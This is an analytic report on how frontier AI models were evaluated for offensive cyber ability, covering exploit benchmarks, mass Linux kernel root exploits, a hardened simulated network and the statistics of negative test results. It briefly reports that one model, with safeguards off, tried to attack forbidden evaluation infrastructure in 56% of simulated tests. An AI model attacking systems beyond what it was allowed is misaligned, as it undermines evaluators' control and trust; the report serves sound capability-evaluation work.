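It also does not explain what "expert-led" means. The experts may only have chosen the targets and checked the results, or they may have steered the model when it got stuck. The first Critical condition excludes human intervention, but OpenAI also summarizes it more loosely as no person guiding each step, which would allow some guidance. The condition also requires exploits in many critical systems, but the examples come from a browser, a browser engine and an operating system. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on all the evidence together. The published examples alone do not fully show that the definition was met, though erring on the side of caution is sensible for a safety decision.

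The announcement does not mention VulnLMP, so it gives no Astra result to compare with those of GPT-5.5 and Sol, and OpenAI may not have run the test on Astra. The evidence that the model itself improved comes mainly from the 20 V8 flaws, where Sol and Astra took the same test. It is unknown how Sol would have done in the expert-led assessments.

The September results describe Astra with the access that approved defenders could get through a tier named Daybreak Blue, which ordinary customers could not use. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure when it could not solve a task. It placed tempting but forbidden targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of tests that simulated the benchmark. Astra never tried to, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

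### GPT-6 Cyber and Firefox

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training in security work. OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, that it trained the model to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. OpenAI rated the model Critical, as it had rated Astra.

OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated them high severity. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Firefox had entered 2026 as "one of the world's most hardened and scrutinized codebases" and that several generations of AI models had helped to harden it further.

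Mozilla's severity scale ranks critical above high, so the 81 flaws alone would not have met a standard of critical severity. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence, reproducible tests and proposed patches. A reproducible test can show that a flaw exists and how to trigger it, but that is well short of a full exploit chain. The model also identified 30 known Firefox issues that were more severe than earlier reports had suggested. OpenAI had found this kind of judgement lacking in GPT-5.5 and Sol, which had trouble telling harmless bugs from useful ones.

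Two other results come closer to what VulnLMP tested for, though OpenAI obtained both with several models working together. In the first, a set of agents combined flaws to break out of isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI had begun to require such machines for high-risk code after the Hugging Face incident, and it used the findings to patch software and tighten network restrictions. The second result concerned Brotli, a widely used data compression format. The models built exploits showing that a critical flaw could let an attacker run code remotely in affected applications. Help Net Security does not report whether a model discovered that flaw.

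GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but still failed more than half of the tasks. A model with this score could still produce many exploits in real software, because ExploitGym assigns the flaw to exploit, while a model searching a large program can work on the flaws it is best able to exploit. An attacker can use the exploits that work regardless of how many other flaws the model abandoned.

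On RemoteExploitBench, which uses business software such as the PostgreSQL database, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. ETV Bharat reports that it failed only one, so the set presumably contained about 20. Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them, which would give it a score of zero. That score would not show that Astra lacked the ability, because OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber from Astra.

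### The Linux kernel runs

The largest result concerns the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and enforces each user's permissions. OpenAI described the work in its report *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) lists the five stages of OpenAI's system: finding flaws, testing them on a running kernel, assessing whether an attacker could exploit them, writing patches, and human review.

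OpenAI ran the system in mid-October without giving the agents a list of flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), a first group of agents picked out the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of its more than 40 million lines of code. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws in those parts within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 (about 75%) in 30 hours.

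That rate is far higher than in a search where most leads are accidental crashes. These agents started by reading the code and proposing specific mistakes in it, so a typical lead already had reasoning behind it. With so many real flaws among the leads, a verifier with a small error rate would produce relatively few false confirmations.

The next agents worked on the most promising flaws, on machines with an ordinary Linux distribution's standard protections switched on. They produced 291 demonstrations of information leaks and 1,169 working exploits that gave root access. Exploits often relied on the same flaw, and after grouping them OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws.

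Each of these exploits achieves local privilege escalation, which means that it gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* stresses that the attacker must already be able to run code there as such a user. Someone attacking over the internet would first need to get that access, for example by stealing an employee's login or breaking into a program that runs without special rights, so the exploit would often be the last step in a full attack.

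Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* counts 588 of the 948 flaws as zero-days, meaning they were previously unknown. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, developers had already fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of the kernel and were publicly discussing 299. Subtracting both from 948 leaves 588, which is probably how OpenAI arrived at the figure. Hardwareluxx describes the tested kernel as a development version. If so, some of the flaws may not yet have reached the kernels most people run.

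In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different zero-day from the one assigned. Those 20 still worked, but they would have made a count of distinct flaws inaccurate and might have led OpenAI to send maintainers a patch for the wrong flaw. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check that each exploit used the intended flaw.

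OpenAI examined a sample of the exploits for new methods and found ten techniques that neither its researchers nor outside specialists in kernel exploitation had seen before. This is some evidence that the model did more than copy published exploits, although OpenAI has withheld the techniques for safety reasons.

Sol had made a similar run in July, which OpenAI reports produced exploits for 166 flaws at a cost of $513,690. ETV Bharat says the run used the same testing system. That system begins with agents searching the kernel, so Sol presumably also found the flaws itself. No published comparison states outright that Sol carried out every stage, or how many of the 166 flaws were previously unknown. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* gives an earlier figure of 24 exploits for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

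GPT-6 Cyber produced 5.7 times as many exploits as Sol, but its October run cost $1,213,430, 2.4 times as much as Sol's. The cost per exploit fell from about $3,090 to about $1,280, so GPT-6 Cyber produced roughly 2.4 times as many exploits per dollar. This comparison is approximate because the runs were three months apart, so the kernel had changed, and because later exploits in a long search are likely to be harder to get than early ones.

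OpenAI estimates that the exploits from October could have earned between $18.9 million and $66.3 million in bounties and hacking contests. This range is generous, since no contest would pay full price for hundreds of exploits of the same kind. OpenAI more plausibly concludes that defenders should assume a well-funded attacker with an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches can become root.

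### Whether Linux contradicts the July result

In the same month that Sol produced exploits for 166 flaws in the Linux kernel, OpenAI reported that Sol could not produce a critical-severity exploit in any tested project. Both can be true, and the simplest explanation is that none of the 166 exploits was of critical severity, even if all of them gave root access. A flaw that lets an ordinary local user take full control of a machine typically scores 7.8 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which is High rather than Critical, because the attacker needs access to the machine first.

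OpenAI's own use of "critical" makes this explanation less convincing. ETV Bharat reports that the company sent Linux maintainers 304 "critical findings" in the autumn. If these include root exploits, OpenAI was applying the word to the kind of flaw Sol had exploited in July. In September, OpenAI had also listed a chain from ordinary user to root among its reasons for rating Astra Critical. The cases are not identical, because Astra's chain combined several flaws in a system OpenAI called hardened, and Astra also had the browser chain. But a reader of the July card would not have guessed that Sol could do anything similar in a major operating system.

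The choice of target may also have mattered. OpenAI has not named any VulnLMP project and mentions only browsers as an example, so the Linux kernel may not have been included. The kernel is hardened and heavily tested, but it is also enormous, and an attacker who already has an account on the machine can reach much of its code. An attacker using a web page must get through several barriers to do comparable damage. A model might well be able to exploit the kernel but not a browser.

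The systems around the model differed too. The Linux system selects promising code, checks each claim on a running machine and passes only the best flaws to the agents that write exploits. It therefore makes some of the choices that OpenAI had described as Sol's bottleneck. In April OpenAI had warned that longer runs or different scaffolding (the program around a model) could bring out abilities its tests had missed. Without knowing the budget for VulnLMP, we cannot tell whether Sol did better on Linux because of the system, the money or the target.

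Refusals are a less likely explanation. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the ordinary version of Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploit chains, while GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95%. OpenAI does not specify in its account of VulnLMP whether the Sol it tested had weaker refusals than the public version. Sol could hardly have sustained campaigns for days and obtained primitives if it had refused as often as the public version, but it might still have refused the final step.

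The Linux result shows that July's negative result covered less than it appeared to. Sol could find flaws in at least one hardened, widely used program and turn them into dozens of working exploits, provided that the attacker already had an account. This does not show that OpenAI should have rated Sol Critical, because the threshold requires exploits in many systems and all 166 were in the Linux kernel.

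### What outsiders have confirmed

OpenAI is the only source for nearly all of these results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* says the same of the November figures and describes independent verification as limited.

| Date in 2026 | Model and test | Result | Rating | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, VulnLMP | Controlled primitives, no full chain | High | Self-reported |
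| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, VulnLMP | One flaw taken further than by GPT-5.5, no full chain | High | Self-reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Linux kernel | Root exploits for 166 flaws | High | Self-reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, expert-led tests | A full browser chain and a chain to root | Critical | Self-reported |
| October | GPT-6 Cyber, Linux kernel | Root exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown | Critical | Self-reported, but developers had repaired 61 of the flaws within ten days |
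| November | GPT-6 Cyber, Firefox | 81 previously unknown flaws | Critical | Graded by Mozilla, which has fixed over 60 |

The Firefox result has the best outside support. Mozilla assigned the severity grades, and Hardwareluxx reports that Mozilla has fixed more than 60 of the flaws. Mozilla is an early user of GPT-6 Cyber, so its praise for the model is not entirely impartial, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the flaws in its own browser.

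The 61 Linux fixes show that at least those flaws were real, whether or not OpenAI reported them first, but they don't confirm that OpenAI's exploits work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, noted "various AI fixes" in a kernel update on 8 November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. He was cautiously hopeful that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, adding "that sounds lovely if true".

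Google's kernelCTF programme may provide a more direct check. It pays researchers for working exploits against Linux kernels that Google sets up. OpenAI says its system produced 21 valid exploits for the programme at a cost of $32,936, and that they would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them.

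## What other tests on real software found

Few outsiders have checked the exploits OpenAI reports, but Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tested the same models on systems they chose themselves. Anthropic has also searched hardened open-source software with one of its models, in a test similar to VulnLMP.

### Current products and fixed goals

Tests with planted flaws are easy to score because the testers know where the flaws are, but planted flaws can be much easier to find than real ones. *The Offensive Frontier*, a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen, describes two tests on compiled programs without source code. In one, models look for planted flaws in a small section of code, and in the other they look for zero-days in a large section. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, models scored near the maximum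 on the planted-flaw test, but all nine scored zero on the zero-day test. The larger amount of code probably explains part of the difference. Because every model scored zero, the zero-day test can't show which of them came closest.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges designed to use real products while still producing scores that testers can compare. Each challenge specifies the system under attack, the goal, and the position from which the model starts. The systems include phones, routers, databases and programs that process images or video, with their usual defences on where the test environment allows it. In one challenge, the model has to build a website that runs code on the computer of anyone who opens it. In another, it starts with only the ability to send a text message to a phone, and must gain access that survives a restart. Irregular doesn't tell the model which flaw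 to look for, and usually doesn't know whether there is one.

To verify success, Irregular hides a secret value that the model can obtain only by reaching the goal. It also leaves markers that reveal partial success. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably extracted information from the phone that the browser should not be able to read.

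Before any model attempts the challenges, Irregular estimates their difficulty and groups them into four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. It considers how closely researchers have examined the software, how strong the software's defences are, and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. It runs models in more than one harness and reports the rate for the best one, so a badly suited harness is less likely to make a model look weak.

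Some FrontierCyber challenges use an old version of a program with a known flaw (an N-day), which the model has to turn into a working exploit. A count of solved challenges therefore mixes the discovery of zero-days with the exploitation of N-days, although Irregular labels the two kinds separately.

Irregular names some of the software in the suite, including the databases PostgreSQL, MongoDB and Redis, without revealing which products had new flaws. OpenAI could probably name some of VulnLMP's targets in the same way.

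### What GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 found

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 19 of 197 challenges. These successes included zero-days in widely used products, one of them a popular open-source database server. An attacker whose account could only read certain data could use that flaw to run commands on the server's operating system with the database program's privileges. Irregular estimates that an experienced person would need several days to find and exploit it.

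Another zero-day affected several current phone models from a major manufacturer, including phones with the latest security updates. A malicious app could read, change or delete other apps' files with no action from the victim beyond installing it.

Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 in Irregular's tests. Like GPT-5.5, it solved all 22 single-skill challenges at least once and 7 of the 11 longer operations, including one that GPT-5.5 had missed. The success rates for Sol and GPT-5.5 were 91% and 92% in vulnerability research and exploitation, 98% and 100% in attacks on simulated networks, and 56% and 54% in avoiding detection.

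GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws that Sol found in FrontierCyber. Irregular concluded that the findings reflected an ability the previous generation already had. Sol's cost per success was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol by much more. Irregular reported that Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones on the later snapshot of FrontierCyber. Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each difficulty level. Astra's zero-days included a flaw in a widely used open-source database that let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. On the longer operations, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

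Neither model solved a single Elite challenge. As with VulnLMP's projects, how much this means depends partly on how many there were.

### Whether GPT-5.5's zero-days contradict VulnLMP

In April, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 could not produce a critical-severity exploit in any project in VulnLMP. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 could identify severe zero-days in databases and phones. Both results can be correct, although they seem to conflict.

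The targets were at least partly different. OpenAI says that VulnLMP includes browsers, whose developers assume that any web page might be hostile. A database server usually has fewer layers between a logged-in user and the program. Phones have strong defences, but they also include many apps and services from the manufacturer that researchers may have examined less closely than a browser engine.

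The flaws may also not be critical. On the CVSS scale, a flaw that lets someone with an ordinary account take over a program across a network typically scores 8.8, which is High. If the damage spreads beyond the program, the score can rise to 9.9, which is Critical. The database flaw could be rated either way, depending on whether the scorer counts access to the operating system as damage beyond the program. The score would also be lower if the scorer judged the attack complex, as Irregular did. The phone flaw needs a malicious app on the device, so it would probably be High.

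Irregular says that GPT-5.5 "identified" the most severe flaws, which doesn't necessarily mean that it exploited all of them. OpenAI required a working exploit.

Chance could also explain some of the difference. Sol solved about one in ten FrontierCyber challenges, many of which have easier goals than a critical-severity exploit. A model with that success rate could easily fail against every project in VulnLMP if it included only a few.

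Irregular found that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets and was unreliable at carrying out whole operations alone, which is close to what OpenAI concluded from VulnLMP. Irregular's results also show that GPT-5.5 could already find serious zero-days in products outside the most heavily defended group. OpenAI's High rating allows for such findings, but someone who read only the negative result in its April card might have assumed that GPT-5.5 posed little danger to up-to-date software.

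### Anthropic's search of open-source software

Anthropic reported a full browser exploit chain in the same month that OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had failed to build one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests, mostly on open-source software. It reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user asked it to.

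Anthropic put a program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection, and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, and ran the program to check. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, Anthropic assigned each copy of the model a different file. The model had already rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. Another copy then reviewed each report and discarded flaws that were real but trivial.

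Anthropic ran several models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause. The scale had five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over which instructions the program runs next. Each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data.

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 (less severe crashes) | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 (full control) |
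|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Measured by crashes alone, Mythos Preview did a little more than twice as well as the older models. The difference was much larger at the higher tiers, where Mythos Preview gained full control in ten cases, all in fully patched software, and the older models in none. Full control was still rare. A random sample of 100 of these entry points would have had only about a 13% chance of including any of the ten, so a laboratory that tests a few targets once each could easily miss this ability.

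Carlini and colleagues also repeated an experiment with flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control over the processor's state in another 29 cases. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox, so the experiment measured exploitation, not discovery. The exploits ran in a JavaScript shell, which lacks much of a full browser, including its sandbox.

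Other Mythos Preview exploits went further. One combined four flaws in a browser and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Another gave a remote attacker with no account full control of a computer running FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. Flaws of this kind typically score 9.8 on the CVSS scale, so this one would be critical under almost any grading system. Carlini and colleagues say the model wrote the FreeBSD exploit autonomously.

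Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on a shared computer, but could not turn it into a working exploit. It also found a 16-year-old flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Anthropic thought it would be hard to exploit and did not consider it critical.

### What the searches cost and what people did

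Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on about a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The worst flaw the model found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and there were several dozen other findings. The run that found the worst flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

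People chose the projects and wrote the first prompt, but Carlini and colleagues say the model then found almost all the flaws on its own. In some cases, researchers built harnesses that let it write exploits without help too. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

After the search, Anthropic sends the most severe findings to outside human experts, who check them before it tells the maintainers. In 198 reviewed reports, these contractors gave the same severity grade as the model 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. From this, Anthropic estimated that its remaining findings included more than a thousand critical flaws. The estimate assumes that the reviewed reports are typical of the rest, which they may not be, because Anthropic sends the most severe ones for review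 first.

Anthropic also relied on a sanitizer to confirm memory errors. It sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and Mozilla confirmed all of them. This is good evidence that the sanitizer rarely gives false alarms about memory errors, but it doesn't show how many flaws it missed.

### How Anthropic's design differs from VulnLMP

Anthropic and OpenAI both give the model the source code of current, hardened software and let it run many investigations in parallel. Anthropic uses many separate runs, each starting from one file, while OpenAI runs campaigns for days and redirects them during that time. Anthropic's full exploit chains show that a strong enough model doesn't always need a system as elaborate as OpenAI's, though a weaker model might still benefit from one.

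Anthropic disclosed the names of several projects it searched, the approximate number of runs and the cost. It also published cryptographic hashes of its reports on unfixed flaws. OpenAI published none of this for VulnLMP in April.

However, Anthropic used its results to show what Mythos Preview could do and to explain why it released the model only to selected partners, so it could choose its most impressive examples. It describes a few failures, but not how many zero-days the model tried and failed to exploit. OpenAI used VulnLMP to argue that a model lacked an ability, so it needs to account for every target and failed attempt. Anthropic's searches would need the same accounting to support that kind of argument.

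Benchmarks of known flaws allow a rough comparison of the two companies' models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 157 of ExploitGym's tasks with the usual defences off, not far ahead of GPT-5.5's 120. On ExploitBench, where V8's heap sandbox stays on, Mythos Preview ran its own code using 21 of the 41 flaws across two versions of the test combined. No other model did this even once in the standard harness.

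Mythos Preview's lead was therefore much larger when the model had to get through a layer of defence, which is consistent with GPT-5.5's failure to build a full chain in VulnLMP. This larger lead also makes it less likely that GPT-5.5 failed only because current browsers had no exploitable flaws left, although the two companies may have tested different browsers or versions.

### Zero Energy

AISI has since tested models on a hardened network instead of a single program. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest cyber range in every run they completed, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

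Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI noted that the earlier ranges lacked defensive software. This time it planted no route for the attacker and added protections such as encrypted internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators' work, and software that automatically looks for attacks on each machine.

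Each model started on a Linux computer with network access but no login details. Its goal was to obtain the hash (a scrambled form) of an administrator's password from the part of the network used for research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the models only this goal. The models formed and tested hypotheses, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

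In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would do this less than 5% of the time.

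| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million, the limit it once used for narrow tasks, at least half of the successful runs would have counted as failures. AISI had already warned that such limits affect how capable a model appears.

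AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

### What the misconfiguration changes

A mistake in the settings of the range's router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. They still had no login details, but AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got in.

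The results therefore show that both models could go from a foothold inside the network to control of the research systems, but not that either could have entered from outside. The mistake was in the range, so Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

No security team watched the network or responded to the attack. A real team might have noticed strange activity during a run of 15 or 42 hours and disconnected the affected machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

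AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company. But the National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK companies' networks on their own.

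A model can succeed in Zero Energy without a zero-day, because an attacker can take over a network through weak settings or by combining features that each work as designed. The result is more relevant to OpenAI's other condition for the Critical threshold, which concerns new attack strategies against hardened targets by a model given only a general goal. Both Astra models came close to doing this, although on one network and from a better starting position than AISI had planned.

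### What each test can detect

Each evaluator defines success differently, so a model can do well in one test and fail another.

| Test | What the model attacks | What a success shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLMP | Unnamed hardened projects, with source code | The model can turn an unknown flaw into a critical-severity exploit | Serious exploits below that grade, and exploits in other kinds of software |
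| FrontierCyber | Current phones, databases and other products | The model can reach a set goal on a real product, sometimes through a known flaw | Flaws that lead somewhere other than the set goal |
| Anthropic's searches | Open-source projects, including browsers and operating systems | The model can find new flaws and exploit some of them | Flaws that cause no memory error, since the searches mostly looked for ones that do |
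| Zero Energy | One simulated company network | The model can take over a network from a foothold inside it | Skill at exploiting browsers or other single programs, and at evading a security team |

FrontierCyber is the best of these for tracking gradual improvement because it has many challenges of varying difficulty and records partial progress. Zero Energy has a single final goal, so a moderate improvement in ability can take a model from no successes to a perfect score. The jump from Sol to Astra looks much larger on Zero Energy than on FrontierCyber, where Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol.

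VulnLMP is closest to the zero-day condition of OpenAI's Critical threshold, but its published results reveal little about models well below that level. Anthropic's five-tier scale gives more detail about them, and Anthropic searched far more projects than a few long campaigns could cover. Zero Energy directly tests whether a model can move through a company's network after its first exploit, which the other two don't measure.

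The evaluators disagree most clearly about Astra. Irregular concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported that the same model built a full exploit chain against a hardened browser and escaped its sandbox. Irregular may have used different targets or smaller budgets, and the experts who led OpenAI's assessments may have helped the model. Whatever the reason, a laboratory that relied on FrontierCyber alone could have missed the ability that OpenAI treated as some of its strongest evidence for a Critical rating.

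## What a negative result does and does not establish

A model can fail a test of an ability it has, as Astra seems to have done in FrontierCyber. VulnLMP might likewise have missed an ability in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of OpenAI's negative results therefore depends on how likely the test is to detect a model that really is Critical.

OpenAI's negative result covers only one version of each model, working in one harness with an undisclosed amount of computation against an undisclosed set of projects. The verifiers confirmed no critical-severity exploit. OpenAI went further in an April system card and wrote that GPT-5.5 "does not have the capability" described in the zero-day condition for Critical. But it also described the results in that card as a lower bound on what the model can do. A lower bound of zero is consistent with any level of ability, so the failure to produce a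 confirmed exploit is not enough on its own to support OpenAI's claim.

### From no exploit to below Critical

The zero-day condition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. A model that meets it should succeed at least once if the test covers enough projects, so zero successes in such a test is evidence that the model does not meet the condition.

A model could defeat many hardened projects and still defeat only a small share of them. If the world depends on 1,000 such projects, a model that can defeat 3% of them can defeat 30, but it would fail against all five projects in a random sample about 86% of the time. Without a number for "many", nobody can say how many failures would be enough to rule out this capability.

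VulnLMP also provides evidence mainly about the zero-day condition. In April, OpenAI argued from GPT-5.5's trouble with new flaws that the model also fell short of the other condition, new end-to-end attack strategies. That inference is reasonable for a network that an attacker can enter only through a new flaw, but weaker for one that an attacker can take over with a stolen password and insecure settings.

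In July, OpenAI listed VulnLMP as its only cyber test for the Critical threshold and no longer included its own cyber ranges in its list of evaluations. The best evidence on the other condition came from AISI. GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI also ran Doing Life, a 23-step range with antivirus software on every machine and outdated protocols disabled. Sol never finished it but reached step 21 in three of ten attempts.

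If a model stops two steps short on a modestly hardened network, that is weak evidence that it could not attack a well-defended one. Sol's failures in Zero Energy are better evidence, but AISI published them almost five months after OpenAI released the model.

### What zero successes can exclude

Suppose a tester picks n projects at random and the model fails against all of them. If the model can defeat a share p of all such projects, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

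p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true share were higher than this bound, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Independent failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3 divided by n. Outsiders can't calculate it for VulnLMP because OpenAI has not disclosed the number of projects.

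No model has solved any of the Elite challenges in FrontierCyber, but the number of failures can be used to calculate an upper bound on each model's solve rate. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 failed 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9, which gives upper bounds of 22% and 28% at 95% confidence. OpenAI reported in September that Astra failed 7, so its bound is 35%. If Astra could solve a third of challenges this difficult, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

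Detecting rare abilities requires far larger samples. Mythos Preview gained full control at about 1 in 700 of the entry points in Anthropic's search. At that rate, a tester would need about 2,100 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

### When the failures are not independent

The bound assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely, which is not true of repeated attempts on the same project.

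If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts would all fail would be 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. A tester who saw 100 failures could then be almost certain that the model's success rate was below 10%.

Now suppose that the success rate differs from project to project and follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9. Beta distributions describe quantities that lie between 0 and 1, and this one also has a mean of 10%. But the model has less than a 1% chance per attempt on about 62% of projects, and a better than even chance on about 8%. If the tester picks one project at random and makes all 100 attempts on it, the chance that they all fail is:

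(0.9/1) × (1.9/2) × (2.9/3) × … × (99.9/100) ≈ 0.59

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. It starts at 90%, then rises to 95% and about 97%, because every failure makes it more likely that the tester has picked a project the model can't exploit. The chance that all the attempts fail is 59%, about 22,000 times what it would be if the attempts were independent, although the average success rate is the same.

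Spreading the attempts over more projects restores most of the lost information:

| How the tester uses 100 attempts | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---:|
| One project, 100 attempts | 59% |
| Ten projects, 10 attempts each | 5% |
| 100 projects, one attempt each | 0.003% |

A tester has to balance the number of projects against the effort spent on each, because a single short attempt on a hardened browser would probably fail even if the model could eventually exploit it. Results from different projects are also not fully independent, since a model that tends to overlook one kind of mistake will tend to do so in every project. A large total number of attempts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems unless the tester also reports how many different projects the attempts covered.

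### How far a failure should lower the estimate

The upper bound applies to the model's success rate, but a laboratory has to decide how likely it is that the model is Critical. It can calculate this probability from the negative result using Bayes' theorem, which requires the probability the laboratory assigned before the test (the prior) and the probability that the test detects the capability in a model that has it (the test's sensitivity).

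An invented example shows how sensitivity might come about. A Critical model has to pass three stages before VulnLMP records a success:

- The campaign has to search a place that contains a flaw the model can exploit (80%).
- If it does, the model has to finish the exploit within the budget (70%).
- If it finishes, the verifier has to accept the exploit (90%).

The whole test has a sensitivity of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5, so it would miss a Critical model about half the time, even though each stage looks fairly reliable.

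Let π be the prior and s the sensitivity, and assume that a model below Critical never produces a confirmed success. After a failed test, the probability that the model is Critical is:

π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

With a prior of 30% and a sensitivity of 0.5, this is about 18%. With a sensitivity of 0.9, it is about 4%.

| Probability of Critical before the test | After a failure, sensitivity 0.5 | After a failure, sensitivity 0.9 |
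|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 43% | 13% |

An 18% chance of releasing a Critical model under safeguards meant for a High one seems too large, given the harms that OpenAI's framework describes. OpenAI doesn't state what chance it would accept.

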